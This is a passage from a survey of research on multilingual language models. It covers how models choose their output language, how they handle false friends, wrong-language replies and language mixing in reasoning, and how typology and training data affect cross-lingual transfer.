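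A reading test with four answer choices per question gave the same result. The test used questions about a passage that the model got right in one language and wrong in another. Copying the hidden state from the successful run into the failed one raised accuracy to 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With a hidden state from a different question, accuracy never got far above the 25% expected by chance. This means that halfway through the network, the hidden state already contains an answer that the model can use when it runs in another language.

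The third stage concerns languages other than English. When the good run translated into one of these, the switch mostly appeared at layers 22 to 24 and was much less reliable than with English. Patching switched at most 44% of outputs between Khmer and Chinese, 12% between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. At layer 24, patches from runs that translated into English switched 76% to 97% of outputs.

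Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on two other models and found the same order. The table gives the layer where each signal first had an effect.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Final target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The evidence for the first two stages comes from large effects and good controls, although in Llama the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13 and is harder to separate from content. The evidence for the final stage is weaker. The layers in the last column come from the pairs of closely related languages, in which few outputs switched. The researchers changed only one position, so the choice between Nynorsk and Swedish may depend on information held elsewhere, such as in the prompt's earlier examples.

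Calling the first stage a "default" to English is also an interpretation. In these pairs, the good prompt specified English output, so the patch may have transferred an instruction to write English that takes effect early. Dumas and colleagues found that in Llama 2 the patch switched the output to Italian before it changed the concept, which suggests that English isn't unique. A possible explanation for both studies is that the output language is set early when it is one the model handles well, and later when it is rarer or has close relatives.

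In Gemma 3, adding and removing hand-checked sparse language features at the last position left the share of English outputs at 0% to 5%, while the ordinary patches raised it to between 76% and 97%. Chou and colleagues and Wong and colleagues successfully steered models from the same family, which seems to contradict this result, but they steered towards languages other than English and didn't limit the change to a single position in the prompt. LangFIR also found hardly any English features that had an effect. The signal for English may therefore be a direction in the hidden states that doesn't match any small set of features.

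### Languages that the prompt doesn't name

Both patching studies use prompts that name the languages. Qian and Scherrer's prompts end with the name of the target language and a colon, and Dumas and colleagues' prompts label every word with its language. These experiments test how a model produces output in a language that the prompt already specifies. They don't show how it infers a language from untagged text.

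The shifts in XLM-R and mBERT come closer, because those models had only the tokens as input. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* provides the best evidence for models that predict the next token. The study trained small models on five languages and gave them unfinished sentences, such as one listing the seasons, in English, French or German. Nothing in the sentence names the language, and the model has to continue in the same one.

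The researchers replaced the model's feed-forward parts with an approximation built from sparse features to trace how one feature affects another. A small set of frequently active features in the last layers had much of the control over the output language. These features got their information from features in the early layers and directly from the token vectors, mostly by simple addition. Suppressing one language's features and activating another's moved the model's predictions towards the second language.

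Bayes' rule also becomes addition when the odds are written as logarithms. If the tokens were independent once the language is known, each would add its own amount to the evidence for one language over another. The late features resemble this running total, though the study didn't check whether their strengths match the probabilities. It did trace a complete path in an untagged model, from the tokens through features that encode the language to the choice of the next word.

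## Behaviour when the text leaves the language unclear

If an untagged model infers the language from the tokens, it should make more mistakes where the tokens are poor evidence of the language, as with a word that two languages share. Misreading the input, for instance by treating a German word as English, shows where this inference fails. A model can also read the input correctly and then answer in another language, but that mistake does not show this.

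### Words that two languages spell alike

Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, tested false friends such as English "gift" and German "Gift". In their first test, a model had to decide whether an English word and a French, German or Spanish word have the same meaning. Llama 3.1 8B was right for 94% of cognates, such as "park" and French "parc", but for only 29% of false friends, where guessing would get half right. For identically spelled false friends, it was right for 6% of the French pairs, 3% of the German ones and none of the Spanish ones. It also classified every identically spelled pair of cognates as having the same meaning, so it was in effect comparing spellings.

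Naming the language in the prompt didn't solve the problem. In a second test, Llama 3.1 had to choose between two definitions of a word in a named language. For false friends, the wrong definition was the word's meaning in the other language. The model chose correctly for 54% of English words and 72% of Spanish ones, with French and German in between. It did only slightly better on cognates. A model trained mostly on English should score well above chance on English words, so the question format may partly explain the low score.

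The third test put the words in sentences. In 'She bought a colorful "balón" for her child', the quoted word is Spanish for "ball", but the sentence was originally about a balloon. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 what language the quoted word was in and what it meant, and two linguists sorted its answers.

| Quoted word | Rest of the sentence | Language named correctly | English meaning given |
|---|---|---|---|
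| French | English | 75% | 69% |
| German | English | 69% | 60% |
| Spanish | English | 77% | 66% |
| English | French, German or Spanish | 73% | 62% |

When Llama 3.1 named the wrong language, it usually gave the language of the rest of the sentence. The averaging formula predicts this error, because the surrounding words make one language much more likely. However, the error rates are high for such an easy test, in which the prompt named the two languages and the spelling often helped, as the accent in "balón" does.

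Llama 3.1 gave the English meaning to 55% of the words it had correctly identified as French, German or Spanish. Its answers seem to reflect both the context and a bias towards English. In an English sentence, the English meaning can be a sensible guess at what the writer meant. But the model also usually kept the English meaning of English words in Spanish sentences, where context alone would have favoured the Spanish meaning. Machine translation produced the non-English sentences, which may have made their context less helpful.

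### False friends in a Dutch-English model

In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026), Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues trained small next-token models on 300 million tokens of Dutch and 100 million of English. They varied which words had one vector for both languages and which had a separate vector for each. They measured surprisal, the prediction loss on a word in bits, for false friends in Dutch sentences. For example, they compared "brand" in "De beelden van de brand" ("The images of the fire") with "kogel" ("bullet"), a word that exists only in Dutch, in the same sentence.

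If the English meaning of "brand" interfered, "brand" should be harder to predict than "kogel". When the languages shared a vector for each false friend, the false friends were instead easier to predict, by about 2.6 bits according to the regression. When each language had its own vector, there was no significant difference.

The researchers attribute the advantage mainly to frequency, since a shared vector is trained on text from both languages. After they accounted for how often each word occurs in English, the remaining difference was not significant. However, the effect of frequency is hard to separate from the effect of sharing, because the comparison words hardly occur in English and the test had only 32 sentence pairs.

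Several Dutch words have already made the language clear by the time the model predicts "brand", so this result doesn't show that the model handles ambiguity well. In every version of the model, the hidden states for the text before a shared word differed clearly between Dutch and English. In addition, surprisal measures how well the model predicts the word's form, not which meaning it assigns, so researchers would have to examine the predictions for the words that follow to detect confusion about the meaning.

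### Short, mixed and closely related text

Very short inputs should cause the most misreading, but evaluations tend to avoid them. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) built the Language Confusion Benchmark, described in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, to test whether chatbots answer in the right language. They score the answers with the language identifier fastText, but only on lines of more than four words, because it is less reliable on shorter ones. They also removed prompts that a single word could answer. Their results therefore provide little evidence about one-word queries.

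The benchmark also leaves out code-switched prompts. Marchisio and colleagues considered word-level language identification too unreliable for automatic scoring, citing earlier work in which language models identified the language of each word in mixed text with F1 scores of 79 to 86. These scores suggest that models misread a fair number of words when languages alternate within a sentence, although labelling words on request is different from understanding them.

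For closely related languages, the evidence is mostly indirect. Llama 3.1 labelled some of Tanwar and colleagues' German words as Dutch. On the Language Confusion Benchmark, the eight best models answered entirely in the prompt's language 92% to 97% of the time for Indonesian, but mostly at least 98% of the time for other languages. Indonesian and Malay are very similar, so the models may have switched to Malay, or fastText may have misclassified correct Indonesian as Malay. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) examines the link between similarity and confusion more broadly by comparing a measure of wrong-language output with measures of language similarity.

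### Chatbots that answer in the wrong language

The Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages in two settings. In the monolingual setting, the prompt is in the same language as the answer the user expects. In the cross-lingual setting, the prompt is in English and asks for an answer in another language.

Let $R$ be the set of responses, $E_L$ those with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ those with a stray word in the wrong language. The two main scores are

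$$\mathrm{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \mathrm{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of responses with every line in the right language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) is the share of those responses that also have no stray words from another language. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in flawless Arabic, its LPR is 1% but its WPR is 100%, so the benchmark also reports their harmonic mean, here 2%.

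For languages in non-Latin scripts, the word check looks for English dictionary words. For languages in Latin script, it looks only for characters from other scripts, so a German answer containing an English word passes.

The table gives line-level pass rates for some of the models. The last column covers the hardest cross-lingual prompts, which are long and contain several instructions.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual | Cross-lingual, complex prompts |
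|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 38.4 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 | 67.7 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 50.5 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 39.0 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 95.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 82.1 |

Misidentifying the prompt's language can't explain the worst of these failures. Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't answer any Korean prompt fully in Korean, although the Korean alphabet makes the language unmistakable. In the cross-lingual setting, the prompt names the output language, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

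A comparison with the models before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, supports this. In six languages, including Korean, the original Llama 2 70B stayed in the prompt's language 98.5% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the tuned version. The original model could infer the language from the prompt, so the tuning must have changed which language it wrote in.

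Marchisio and colleagues reproduced a milder version of this effect by tuning the base Command R model. Its monolingual pass rate was 86.2% before tuning, 77.8% after tuning on English instructions and 74.3% after further training on English preference data. When 10% of the instruction data was in other languages, the pass rate rose to 98.3%.

Random sampling contributes to the smaller slips. Chatbots usually pick each token at random from a "nucleus", the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 75%. In 15 Chinese answers, Command R switched to English at nine points. The nucleus held an average of 3.6 tokens at these points and 1.6 elsewhere. When several continuations are plausible, one may be an English word, and the model sometimes picks it. Nine switches are a small sample, but the effect of temperature also suggests that sampling plays a part.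 The average word-level pass rate was 86.5% with more random sampling (a temperature of 1), compared with 97.2% when the model always chose the most likely token.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still study the problem in smaller open models. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B often switched whole lines, mostly to English. *TLPO* (2026) tests a remedy on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B. It scores English words once as neutral and once as errors, because English terms are normal in many languages. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) adds a score for individual tokens based on their script, which can't distinguish English from German. Because the studies use different scoring methods, their pass rates are hard to compare.

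Wrong-language output also makes transfer harder to measure. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) argues that if a model doesn't write in the target language, its output can't validly be used to judge how well its ability transferred. A low score could mean the model can't do the task in that language, or only that it did the task in English.

### Fine-tuned in English, answering in English

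The same problem appears in zero-shot transfer when the model has to write text. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, the ordinary model in the mmT5 comparison, to summarise English how-to guides, then had it summarise guides in 17 other languages.

Larger models used the correct language more often, and so did models tuned by training fewer parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest mT5, with 300 million parameters, never wrote its Russian summaries in Russian, while the largest, with 13 billion, did so 57.5% of the time. Vu and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input. This raised the figures to 10.1% for the smallest model and 84.4% for the largest. In Thai, the largest model's summaries scored 37.4 for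 overlap with human summaries after prompt tuning and 30.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, although prompt tuning was worse in English.

With more trainable vectors, the model learns the task better but also forgets other languages more. For Thai, increasing the number of vectors from 1 to 10 raised the largest model's summary score by 4.8 points, even though it wrote less Thai. Increasing the number to 100 lowered both the score and the amount of Thai.

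Native speakers of Hindi and Vietnamese read 50 summaries from each method. Ordinary fine-tuning often produced English sentences with Hindi or Vietnamese words in them, but these summaries still captured the guides' content reasonably well, and a bilingual reader could follow them. The researchers call the failure "catastrophic forgetting", because training on English alone made the model worse at writing other languages.

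Two remedies made the model more likely to write in the target language. The first mixes 1% of unlabelled text in that language into training, using the original pretraining task, and it helped in every case tested. The second splits the trained vectors into a task half and a language half. After training on English summaries, the user replaces the English language half with, say, the Thai one, which then acts as a language tag. With this second method, the summaries didn't always improve.

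### Whether hidden states can be too language-neutral

Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, offer another explanation. They argue that fine-tuning on one language makes translations more alike in the hidden states, which helps classification but harms writing. To describe the difference between tasks, they define label overlap as the share of translated pairs with the same correct output:

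$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\,l(c_s^i) = l(c_t^i)\,\right]$$

Here $c_s^i$ and $c_t^i$ are a text and its translation, $l$ gives the correct output, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match. The value of $d$ is 100% for sentence classification and was 0.13% for summaries, where the matches were mostly numbers and names. Identical hidden states for a text and its translation would therefore suit a classifier, but a model that generates text would produce the same words for both and be wrong in at least one language.

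One study fine-tuned the 580-million-parameter mT5 on English and correlated its transfer to other languages with the average cosine similarity between its representations of translations. The rank correlation was 0.89 for part-of-speech tagging and 0.91 for recognising paraphrases. For writing summaries, titles and story endings, it was between −0.33 and −0.39. The negative correlations are much weaker, and all five correlations are based on only four target languages.

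On this account, fine-tuning erases the language from the encoder's hidden states, so the decoder can no longer identify the input language. With forgetting, the decoder still has that information but writes English anyway. The mixed summaries from the largest mT5 fit forgetting better, since Hindi words would hardly appear if no trace of Hindi reached the decoder. So does the finding that mmT5 needed part of its decoder frozen to keep writing in the right language. But Li and Murray used a smaller model, and both processes could occur together.

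Their remedies don't settle the question either. Replacing some English examples with Chinese ones improved summaries in 13 of 15 other languages. The swap made the hidden states less alike, but it also gave the model examples in which the output language depends on the input.

They also chose the version of each model whose hidden states were least similar between a text and its translation. On Chinese summaries, choosing versions this way gave a score of 26.5, compared with 22.4 when choosing the version that did best in English. Similarity tends to rise during fine-tuning, so the method may simply favour earlier versions that have forgotten less.

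### Reasoning models that mix languages

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and these steps sometimes switch language. DeepSeek encountered this with R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs. The rewards depended only on correct answers and the required format. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model sometimes combined English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

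$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

Calculating this reward requires knowing the target language, so training uses a language label even though the model's input contains none.

To measure how the reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reasoning became steadily less consistent without the reward and remained stable with it. The reward left results in mathematics about the same and made results in coding slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people find the output easier to read. *Think Natively* (2025) reports a clearer trade-off. Removing a similar reward improved accuracy, but the model answered every question in English.

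Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between Chinese and English on 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | Chinese prompts with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, pretraining only | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, reasoning model | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B, later version | 29.2% | 0.48% |
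| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 0.38% |

With English prompts, each of these models switched languages in at most 0.6% of problems. Li and colleagues note that R1 switched in more problems than R1-Zero, contrary to DeepSeek's account, and suggest that the way they chose tokens may be the reason. Another possible explanation is that R1 wrote a smaller share of its tokens in the other language (last column), which is close to what DeepSeek's reward measures.

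One experiment tested whether mixing languages helps by blocking English tokens while QwQ-32B-Preview reasoned about Chinese prompts. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points on the mathematics problems but rose on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. Blocking English also removes technical terms for which the model may not have a good Chinese equivalent, so the drop in mathematics accuracy doesn't show that mixing languages is itself useful.

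Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found that models mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and that mixing increased with difficulty. They restricted the reasoning, but not the final answer, to particular scripts. For logic puzzles in Hindi, reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%, while reasoning in the prompt's own script gave the worst results for Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one. The benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning in a language the model handles well, not from mixing itself.

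The final answers were mostly in the language of the prompt, even when the reasoning was in another language. A model that reasons in English about a Hindi puzzle and then answers in Hindi has still identified the language of the question.

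## Benchmark surveys: how transfer falls with distance between languages

A model can identify a language easily and still do a task badly in it. Japanese is easy to identify from its characters, but when Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to label parts of speech in English, it labelled only 49.4% of Japanese words correctly, compared with 87.1% of Bulgarian words. mBERT was pretrained on both languages, and neither uses the Latin alphabet. Researchers survey many languages to find out what such differences depend on.

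### The transfer gap

Let $S_{a \to b}$ be the score of a model fine-tuned on language $a$ and tested on language $b$. The transfer gap is the source score minus the target score:

$$G_{a \to b} = S_{a \to a} - S_{a \to b}$$

For XLM-R on XNLI, with English as the source, the gap is 15.2 points for Swahili and 15.3 for Urdu.

The gap also depends on how hard each language's test is. Pires and colleagues' tagging results for Hindi and Urdu, which have very similar grammar, show how misleading this can be:

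| Fine-tuned on | Tested on Hindi | Tested on Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| Urdu | 91.1 | 93.8 |

The gap is 11.2 points from Hindi to Urdu but only 2.7 from Urdu to Hindi. It splits into two parts:

$$G_{a \to b} = (S_{a \to a} - S_{b \to b}) + (S_{b \to b} - S_{a \to b})$$

The first bracket compares the model's scores on the two languages when it has labelled examples in each. The second is the loss from replacing target-language examples with source-language ones, the gap that Deshpande and colleagues measured in their experiments with altered languages. This loss is 7.9 points from Hindi to Urdu and 6.0 from Urdu to Hindi, so transfer is almost equally good in both directions. Most of the apparent asymmetry comes from mBERT scoring 3.3 points lower on Urdu than on Hindi even with labelled examples in each.

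The same correction can change which language seems to transfer best. When Conneau and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R to find names in English text, it scored 12.1 points lower on Dutch than on English, and 14.3 points lower on Spanish. Compared with models fine-tuned on the target language, it scored 11.7 points lower on Dutch and 11.1 points lower on Spanish.

Most languages have no labelled training data, so surveys usually report only the raw gap with English, not how much of it comes from the lack of training examples in the target language. For XNLI, machine translations of the English training set allow a rough estimate. After fine-tuning on the translations in all of XNLI's languages, XLM-R scored 78.0% in Swahili and still 89.1% in English, so adding Swahili examples narrowed the gap from about 15 points to 11. The remaining gap may exist because XLM-R is worse at Swahili, the Swahili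 test is harder or the translations in the training data are poor.

Many tests are translations. Translators produced XNLI's test sets from English. For XQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, Artetxe and colleagues had professionals translate 240 English paragraphs and 1,190 questions into ten languages. Translation keeps the content the same, which makes the tests easier to compare. But a translator's mistake can make the official answer wrong, which widens the gap between English and the other languages. Translated sentences may also stay closer to English than sentences a native speaker would write, which narrows the gap.

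Tokenization also affects the gap, because a tokenizer splits words into more pieces in some languages than in others. In *From Zero to Hero*, Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) limited XNLI inputs to 128 tokens, and text in a language with more tokens per word reaches that limit sooner. In the tagging experiments on mBERT, the prediction for a word's first piece counted as the prediction for the whole word.

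### Word order and script in mBERT

Pires and colleagues compared transfer between 41 languages using six features of word order, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns. Tagging accuracy rose with the number of features that two languages shared. They also grouped the languages by the usual order of subject, verb and object:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on verb-middle languages | Tested on verb-final languages |
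|---|---|---|
| Verb-middle languages, such as English | 81.6 | 66.5 |
| Verb-final languages, such as Japanese | 64.0 | 64.2 |

"How Multilingual is Multilingual BERT?" concludes that transfer works best between languages with the same word order. In its part-of-speech tagging tests, models fine-tuned on subject-verb-object (SVO) languages did much better on SVO targets than models fine-tuned on subject-object-verb (SOV) languages. But the SVO-trained models also did slightly better on SOV targets. Adjective order shows the same pattern. On targets that put adjectives before the noun, models fine-tuned on languages that put them after it averaged 75.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for models fine-tuned on languages that put them before it.

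The 81.6% may result as much from shared ancestry as from word order. The verb-middle group consists mostly of European languages, many of them closely related, while the verb-final group includes Basque, Japanese, Tamil and Turkish, which are not known to be related to each other.

mBERT transferred between languages with different scripts. On named entity recognition in 16 languages, it scored between 40 and 70 out of 100 even for language pairs whose names shared almost no word pieces. BERT trained only on English scored near zero between languages with different scripts.

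### Grammar, data and the kind of task

Lauscher and colleagues extended the comparison to five tasks and 21 languages, always with English as the source. The table gives mBERT's transfer gap for the five target languages they tested on every task. Parsing here means finding which word each word depends on.

| Task | English score | Russian | Turkish | Chinese | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
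| Parsing | 92.3 | 23.5 | 41.2 | 40.9 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| Parts of speech | 95.5 | 9.5 | 26.6 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| Finding names | 92.3 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 |
| XNLI | 82.8 | 13.5 | 20.6 | 13.6 | 17.3 | 21.3 |
| XQuAD | 71.1 | 19.2 | 34.2 | 22.9 | 24.7 | 28.6 |

No single ranking of languages fits all five tasks. Chinese has a far larger gap than Russian in parsing but almost the same gap on XNLI. Hindi belongs to the same language family as English, yet its XNLI gap is larger than Chinese's.

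To explain the scores, the researchers measured the similarity between languages with URIEL, a database that describes each language with vectors (lists of numbers) for its syntax, sound system, inventory of sounds, family and location. For each kind of vector, the similarity of two languages is the cosine between their vectors. One minus this similarity is a typological distance when the vectors describe grammar or sounds. The next table shows how strongly mBERT's score in a target language correlated with the language's syntactic similarity to English and with the size of its Wikipedia, which mBERT was pretrained on.

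| Task | Syntactic similarity | Amount of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Parts of speech | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Finding names | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| XNLI | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| XQuAD | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Lauscher and colleagues conclude that structural similarity matters most for parsing and tagging, while the amount of text matters more for tasks that require understanding. They reason that a model can learn the outlines of a grammar from little text but needs much more to learn what words mean.

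This is plausible, but each correlation comes from only 10 to 14 languages. With 14 targets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.87, and from about 0.40 to 0.92 for 0.77, so the XNLI results can't show which factor matters more. The correlations in the table also don't establish causes. Similarity in sound systems was the best predictor of XLM-R's XQuAD scores, with a correlation of 0.85, although XLM-R processes only text. Phonological similarity must therefore be a proxy for something else, and syntactic similarity could be too.

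An experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence that the tasks differ. After fine-tuning mBERT on English, the researchers fine-tuned it further on a small number of labelled examples in the target language. Ten randomly chosen sentences raised the average parsing score from 59.0 to 69.3, and the ten longest sentences raised it to 73.5. On XNLI, ten examples made no difference, and even 1,000 added only 2.2 points. Every word in a parsed sentence is labelled, so ten sentences carry more information than ten XNLI pairs, but hardly more than 1,000 pairs. mBERT therefore seems to learn most of what it needs for parsing during pretraining and to lack only the link between the target language and the labels, while on XNLI it seems to lack more than that link.

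### Adding text and adding languages

Because Swahili and English differ in grammar, family and amount of text at once, a direct test has to change the text and leave the languages alone. Conneau and colleagues did this with a small model for seven languages, which they pretrained once on Wikipedia and once on their much larger web corpus. These are its XNLI scores after fine-tuning on English:

| Pretraining text | English | French | German | Russian | Chinese | Swahili | Urdu |
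|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 82.3 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| Web text | 85.7 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 71.2 | 66.9 |

Swahili rose by 10.4 points, and its gap to English shrank from 21.5 to 14.5. Its grammar was the same in both cases, so a shortage of suitable text must have caused a good part of the original gap. Urdu gained less, and its gap shrank only from 20.0 to 18.8. Web text also differs from Wikipedia in subject and style, so quantity may not explain the whole improvement.

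Extra training text seems to help less once a language has plenty. XLM-R's corpus contains about 23 billion tokens of Russian, 5.5 billion of Bulgarian and 4.3 billion of Greek, but on XNLI the model scored 81.2% in Russian, below its 84.0% in Bulgarian and 82.9% in Greek.

Adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually lowers its scores, an effect Conneau and colleagues call the "curse of multilinguality". They trained small models of the same size on Wikipedia text in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text, which can benefit from similar languages with more. Beyond 15, scores fell in all languages. Average XNLI accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

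The cause appears to be competition for a limited number of parameters. Widening the layers from 768 to 960 numbers per hidden state brought a 30-language model back to the level of the 7-language one, but at 100 languages even 1,152 numbers weren't enough. The researchers attribute this to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 tokens in all these models, or about 21,000 per language with 7 languages and 1,500 with 100. In a separate test with 100 languages, enlarging the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised average accuracy by 2.8 points, even with narrower layers to keep the total size constant.

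XLM-R shows that a larger model and more training data can outweigh the curse of multilinguality. It covers 100 languages, as the older XLM did, but scored 15.7 points higher in Swahili and 11.4 higher in Urdu. Part of the gap between high- and low-resource languages also depends on how developers sample the training text. Sampling more from high-resource languages improved results in English and French and worsened them in Swahili and Urdu, while sampling less did the reverse.

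### Sixty-five source languages

When a survey uses English as the only source language, low accuracy on a target language could mean that the language is hard for the model or just that it is far from English. In *Make the Best of Cross-lingual Transfer*, de Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2022) fine-tuned a separate copy of the smaller XLM-R to label parts of speech in each of 65 languages, then tested every copy on 105 languages. Average accuracy was 94.1% when source and target were the same language and 57.4% when they differed.

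They fitted a regression to estimate how much each property of a language pair contributes when the others stay the same. Whether XLM-R had pretraining text in the target language mattered most. The other properties of the pair had these effects:

| Property of the language pair | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Basic words as different as possible, compared with as similar as possible | −12.7 |
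| Same language family | +6.8 |
| Same type of writing system, such as two alphabets | +3.6 |
| Same writing system | +1.4 |
| Same order of subject, object and verb | +1.3 |

Word order adds only 1.3 points here, although it separated some groups of languages by more than 17 points in the mBERT experiments. Related languages tend to share word order, and the regression attributes most of that shared advantage to family and vocabulary. Word order can therefore have a large effect despite its small coefficient, as it did in the experiments with reversed sentences.

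The effect of similarity in basic words is also hard to interpret, because the measure compares the pronunciation of 40 common words, while XLM-R receives only spelling. De Vries and colleagues point out that measures of linguistic distance tend to agree, so this one probably captures relatedness in general. It was informative mainly for closely related languages, since accuracy varied widely among pairs with very different words.

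English ranked 19th of the 65 source languages, with an average accuracy of 62.4%, while Romanian came first with 67.2% and Swedish second with 65.9%. But 45 of the sources and more than half the targets are Indo-European, which favours a European source. Some close relatives are each other's best source, such as Finnish and Estonian, or Hindi and Urdu. Japanese and Chinese are also each other's best source, although they belong to different families. The researchers mention the many Chinese loanwords in Japanese, and the two languages also share characters.

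Some source languages may have transferred badly because their training data was poor. Marathi, Hebrew and Tamil were the only sources with fewer than 200 training sentences, and all three transferred badly. The model fine-tuned on Arabic labelled only 75.9% of Arabic words correctly and did better on Ukrainian. But with more than 10,000 training samples, accuracy in other languages began to fall while accuracy in the source language kept rising.

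### Predicting transfer from typology

In *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (September 2026), Harmsen, Garst and colleagues studied how well grammar alone can predict transfer. They used results from ATLAS, an earlier project that measured how much pretraining on one language helps another. This differs from zero-shot transfer, where the source language supplies task examples. Their data covers 24 languages, or 552 ordered pairs.

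They described each language by 387 features from two typological databases, such as whether it has articles or prepositions. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the transfer score from the features of both languages. To test it, they held out every pair involving one language, trained on the rest and predicted the scores of the held-out pairs. The predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.705 and accounted for about half of their variation.

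A control model that used only each language's script, family, branch of the family, region and Wikipedia size reached 0.62, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. The 0.705 is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the forest's settings using the same languages they tested it on. When they chose the settings without the test language, the correlation fell to 0.58. Grammar may therefore predict transfer no better than script, ancestry and resources do.

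The test is also weak when only one language of a pair is new, because the forest has already learned from other pairs how good the familiar language is as a source or target. The 387 features can identify that language as well as its name would. When both languages were new, the correlation was about 0.41, which is the better estimate for predicting transfer between untested languages.

Overall typological similarity, reduced to one number per language pair, had a correlation of only 0.037 with transfer, whereas Lauscher and colleagues found correlations of about 0.9 between syntactic similarity and scores. The two studies measure different kinds of transfer, but the choice of source languages may also matter. When English is the only source, the languages most similar to it also tend to have the most text. With 24 sources, many similar pairs, such as two Indian languages, have much less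 text.

English was the best source language on average in the ATLAS data. After Harmsen and colleagues subtracted the estimated effects of article counts, script, ancestry and geography, it lost first place to Marathi and Filipino. The top language varied when they repeated the analysis, so the sounder conclusion is that much of English's lead comes from resources. Their sample also lacks Spanish and German.

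### The cost of always using English

Developers with a new target language need to know which source to choose more than they need an explanation. Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, measured the cost of a wrong choice on ten tasks with XLM-R and mT5. If $p_{\text{best}}$ is the score from the best available source and $p_{\text{chosen}}$ the score from the chosen one, the loss is

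$$\mathrm{PL} = 100 \cdot \frac{p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{chosen}}}{p_{\text{best}}}$$

A source language that gives a score of 60 when the best would give 80 has a loss of 25%. The table shows the average loss with XLM-R for five ways of choosing the source language. Genetic distance measures how far apart two languages are in the family tree. The six distances in the fourth row cover grammar, ancestry, geography, script, basic words and Wikipedia size. The trained ranker uses transfer results on other target languages to learn how to combine these distances.

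| Way of choosing the source | Topics (SIB-200) | Topics (Taxi1500) | Parts of speech | Finding names | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always English | 13.0 | 44.9 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 35.8 |
| Smallest typological distance | 27.6 | 46.0 | 24.3 | 16.7 | 32.6 |
| Smallest genetic distance | 23.9 | 63.1 | 22.2 | 18.2 | 32.1 |
| Smallest average of six distances | 27.9 | 29.9 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
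| Trained ranker | 24.9 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 14.5 | 23.8 |

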